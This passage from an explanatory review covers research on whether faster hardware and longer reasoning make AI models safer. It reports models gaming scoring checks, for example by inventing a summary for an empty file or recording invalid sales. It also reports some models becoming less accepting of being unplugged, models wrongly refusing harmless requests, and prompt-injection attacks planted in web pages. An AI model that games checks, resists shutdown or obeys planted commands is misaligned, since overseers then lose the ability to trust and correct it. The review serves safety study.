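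Lin and Wang tried letting a slow model correct a quick one while the task was running. They calculated from separate recordings that the best pair would be right 69.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for its quick model alone. The correction needs a rule for when it applies. With one update per second, letting late corrections replace newer answers reduced one pair's accuracy from 56.7% to 49.4%, below that of the quick model alone.

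### What games leave out

All these scores measure how often a model achieves what someone asked it to do. A rise from 9% to 57% would make an assistant more useful, but it would also make a program that attacks computer networks more harmful. The games show that a faster model could reach more of its goals in time, but not which goals it would pursue.

Mistakes in these studies also have few lasting consequences. A player that loses can start again, and Pan and colleagues' coach relied on replaying saved games, which is seldom possible after a real accident. Lin and Wang weight every wrong moment equally, so a second of recording someone's card number counts the same as a second of showing the wrong status badge. However carefully the researchers control the clock, 100 games are too few to reliably reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

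Slowing a game slows everything in it, including opponents. A faster chip would not slow a rival program running on the same chip, so the gain against that rival could be much smaller. Aggarwal and Welleck leave open whether progress on their games would carry over to complete games or physical equipment.

None of the games includes a person trying to stop the player. Pan and colleagues warn that a fast player could repeat a harmful instruction many times before anyone intervened, and that sharing instructions among several models would spread the fault, but they did not test this. Someone could test the effect of speed by adding a slow supervisor to one of these games and counting, at each speed, how many harmful moves the player completes before the supervisor stops it.

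## Whether longer thought makes a model act more safely

A slow supervisor has less to stop if the player seldom tries a harmful move. Speed alone can't change what the player chooses in a given situation, but longer thought can, for better or worse. If owners use faster chips to let the player think longer, they may therefore change how safely it behaves as well as how much it achieves.

Some people expect longer thought to make a model safer, because it gives the model time to catch mistakes and apply rules properly. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) compares a model applying safety rules to a judge applying the law, who may rule better with more time to think. Others expect longer thought to make a model less safe, since a quick answer may be harmless only because the model had no time to find a harmful plan or an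 excuse for one.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) that whether more thought makes a model act more or less safely should depend on where the bad behaviour comes from. More thought should make a model reconsider if it cheats on impulse but reasons decently, and should make it cheat more if it reasons its way to cheating.

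### Comparing a model with itself

To isolate the effect of thought, an experiment has to change how much a model thinks while keeping the program the same. Many well-known results instead come from comparing two different programs. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) makes both kinds of comparison. In one of its games, four players each decide whether to put their money into a shared pot, which is doubled and then split equally. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they put in, so keeping the money always earns them more, but if everyone contributes, they all double their money.

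Each model played 100 single rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 times, and its reasoning model o1 only 20 times. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time, and its "Thinking" version twice. Each pair consists of two different models, so training may explain the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single model whose thinking users can switch on, and its contributions fell only from 99 to 93 with thinking on.

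Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself think longer, by having it work through the decision in steps. With 15 steps, it contributed 33% of the time. This is a large effect within one model, but the steps may have pushed it towards selfishness. In one trial, the last step it set itself was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Keeping the money is also the standard game-theoretic choice in a single round, so the result is only weak evidence of danger.

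*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found a similar confusion in tests of what it calls "warm restraint". When the researchers switched thinking on in 11 models, none scored significantly worse and three scored better. Large drops appeared only between reasoning models and chat models that developers had trained separately. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found an effect of training in four pairs of open models, where the version with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated 32% to 170% more often than the version before it.

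The safety reports that companies published with their models in late 2026 also compare different models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with over 54,000 coding tasks. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. Neither comparison measures how a model's behaviour changes when its owner raises the effort setting. According to Forkast, a news site, the safety lab Apollo Research found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high effort, but that figure alone can't show whether the effort caused the awareness.

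### Attacks and harmful requests

The best evidence that more thought makes a model safer comes from attacks on models that have been given clear rules. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether attackers could make OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini disobey a simple instruction, for example by planting a command in a web page that the model had to read. When the models had more time to think, the attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. In some cases a little extra thought helped the attacker at first, probably because following the attacker's instructions also takes some computation.

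But when the rules were vague, attackers sometimes kept finding loopholes no matter how long the model thought. For example, it can be unclear whether an answer about plagiarism gives general information or practical help.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also resist attacks better with more thought. But the effect reversed when attackers could see the reasoning. Each extra line of reasoning can reveal something the final answer would leave out. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra thought helps most in models that are already fairly robust.

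The results are less encouraging for plainly harmful requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often four sizes of Qwen3 gave unsafe answers with thinking off and with it on.

| Parameters | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

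The increase in the largest of these could be due to chance. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) also found more harmful answers with thinking on at every size of Qwen3 it tested, using 2,000 requests. But *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer, and only the smallest and largest riskier. The studies used different requests, so even within one family of models, whether thinking makes a model safer seems to depend on what people ask.

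*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer harmful answers as the researchers shortened its reasoning, and the fewest when it did no reasoning. On one of the two sets of requests, the rate of harmful answers hardly changed until the researchers had removed almost all the reasoning.

A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on tests that use only harmful requests. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) therefore also counted how often models wrongly refused harmless ones. They gave four open models 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests, running each request 32 times with thinking and 32 times without. Thinking changed the majority decision on at most 30% of requests, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and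 answering harmless ones. Thinking made three models more likely to comply overall and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

Most decisions seem to be settled before the visible thinking starts. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one run that would end in refusal and one that would end in compliance, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model.

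Thought may help more when the harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests that scatter the parts of a harmful request through a long text, so the model has to put them together to recognise the request. Higher effort led to safe answers more often at every text length, although the gains shrank.

### Cheating, honesty and shutdown

*Specification gaming* means scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' eight tests, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the article files is empty. The scoring program checks only that every summary exists and has the right format, so a model can pass by inventing a summary for the empty file.

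Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all cheated more at high effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three. For some of the models, low effort allowed 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort allowed 16,000. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six cheating more at high effort.

However, every model cheated less at high effort in at least one test. When a model could reach a sales target by recording invalid sales, more effort made the Claude models cheat less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more. The two Claude models also cheated at least as much with no reasoning as at any other setting. In a separate set of reasoning tasks, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts with each increase in effort.

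In *Think Before You Lie*, by contrast, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made models more honest. They asked models what someone should do when honesty would mean losing something. In one case, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Six open models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they had to reason first. Their honesty generally increased as the required reasoning grew from one sentence to 64. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but setting its effort to low, medium or high made almost no difference.

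Better arguments don't seem to explain this. Yuan and colleagues gave another model the reasoning without the conclusion and asked it to guess the recommendation. It was right 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest, but only 53% when it was deceptive, which is about chance. Deceptive answers also flipped more often when they reworded a question or ran it again. The researchers think honest answers are more stable, so almost any further thinking tends to move a model towards them. If they are right, longer thought helps only where a model's most stable answer is also the safe one. They measured only advice, and a model might advise honesty but act differently under pressure.

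Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models how they would feel about developers unplugging them, for instance to make way for a better assistant. As reasoning grew longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being unplugged fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1.

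Sonnet 4's 13-point fall is one of the most quoted results in this area, but it is easy to overstate. Gema and colleagues highlighted this task out of 15 because its pattern was clear, while most of the others showed flat or noisy trends. With so many combinations of task and model, some clear trends would appear by chance. Sonnet 4's responses also often expressed doubt about whether its preference for survival was real or simulated, and choosing an answer in a questionnaire is very different from resisting shutdown.

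### Errors that thought does not catch

Gema and colleagues also gave models very easy questions with distractions. For example, a question might say that someone has an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time after long reasoning, because it tried to use the irrelevant numbers. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that four models gave spurious statistics about as much credit as a plausible method, whether thinking was on or off.

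When a model thinks for longer, it can also come up with a sensible rule and apply it where it doesn't fit. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthy dog standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in. Only the e-book reader is at risk, but models often choose to move the dog first. When the researchers inserted a general rule about putting people or animals before property into the reasoning, four models made such choices 19 to 38 percentage points more often. In eight selected scenes, Qwen3.5-27B with thinking always judged correctly which side was at greater risk, but still chose the person or animal 58% of the time.

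Errors also differ in how consistent they are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when it answers a question many times, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error, so a model that always picks the same wrong answer has an incoherence of zero. They connect bias to the fear that an AI will consistently pursue a wrong goal, and variance to failures more like industrial accidents.

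Hägele and colleagues' best-known finding is that errors become more incoherent as models reason for longer. Harder questions take more thought, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. But nobody had told the model to think longer in those runs, so it may have rambled because it was already confused. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An owner who increases the effort setting should therefore not expect more erratic behaviour just because long runs tend to be erratic.

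Averaging several runs reduces variance but doesn't change bias. If a model's error is 10, with 4 from bias and 6 from variance, averaging four independent runs cuts the variance to 1.5 and the total to 5.5. More runs can bring the total close to 4, but never below it. Averaging works for answers to a question, but rarely for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

### Agents among other agents

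Higher effort can change what an agent pays attention to. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared default and high effort in six models. At high effort, five scored 2.7 to 5.7 points higher as teammates, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.7 points lower. Kimi struggled with 28 tasks in which the shared workspace contained a problem that was nobody's responsibility. It could solve all of these tasks alone at either setting, but in a team it passed 52% of runs at default effort and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It thought more about its own assignment and read less of the rest of the workspace. In the high-effort runs that it failed, it never raised the problem.

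A model that thinks longer may look safer when it is only more careful. In a hidden-identity game in *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5-mini played an impostor who had to kill the other players before they finished their missions. Raising its reasoning effort cut its win rate from 58% to 21% over 24 matches, because it kept delaying attacks until there would be no witnesses and the other players finished first. This might look like an improvement on a test that counted attacks. But if the victims had no missions to finish, the more patient impostor could well be more dangerous.

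### Whether a safety test carries over

More thought made models better at resisting attacks on clear rules and more honest in their advice, but it often made them more willing to cheat or to answer harmful requests. Because the direction of the effect varies by task and sometimes by model, a test at one effort level is weak evidence of how a model will act at another.

A model's average score can stay the same while its results on individual questions change. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that the model Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low. But at medium effort it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort, so it must have solved 21 that it had not solved at low effort. Similarly, a model could give harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 requests at both settings, but to different requests at each. A filter built around the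 20 from one setting would then do little at the other.

Gema and colleagues recommend testing across the full range of reasoning lengths, which is expensive. If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. OpenAI offers GPT-6.1 Sol at five effort levels, so testing each level separately takes 15,000 trials, and trials at the highest levels cost the most.

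Testers also need to check that the effort setting changes how much the model thinks. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two GPT-OSS models wrote about the same number of tokens at low, medium and high effort, so identical behaviour at all three would show very little about the effect of longer thought. If a model recognises tests more often when it thinks longer, high-effort tests may make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

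Faster hardware alone is a simpler case. If a faster service leaves the policy unchanged, each answer is as likely as it was in testing, so tests of single decisions still apply. The owner can check that the policy is unchanged by sending the same requests to both services many times and comparing the answers.

Test results that depend on timing don't carry over to faster hardware. Suppose an agent shows its owner a draft email, finishes its other work, and then sends the email unless she has objected. In testing, the other work takes ten minutes. On a machine 100 times faster, it takes six seconds. The agent follows the same rule, but its owner no longer has enough time to object. Results that depend on how many runs the agent completes a day don't carry over either, since the faster agent completes more.

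If the agent thinks until a time limit, a faster machine may change its choices too. Before buying a machine ten times faster, the owner can test for this by giving the old one ten times as long per decision, provided nothing in the task changes while the agent thinks.
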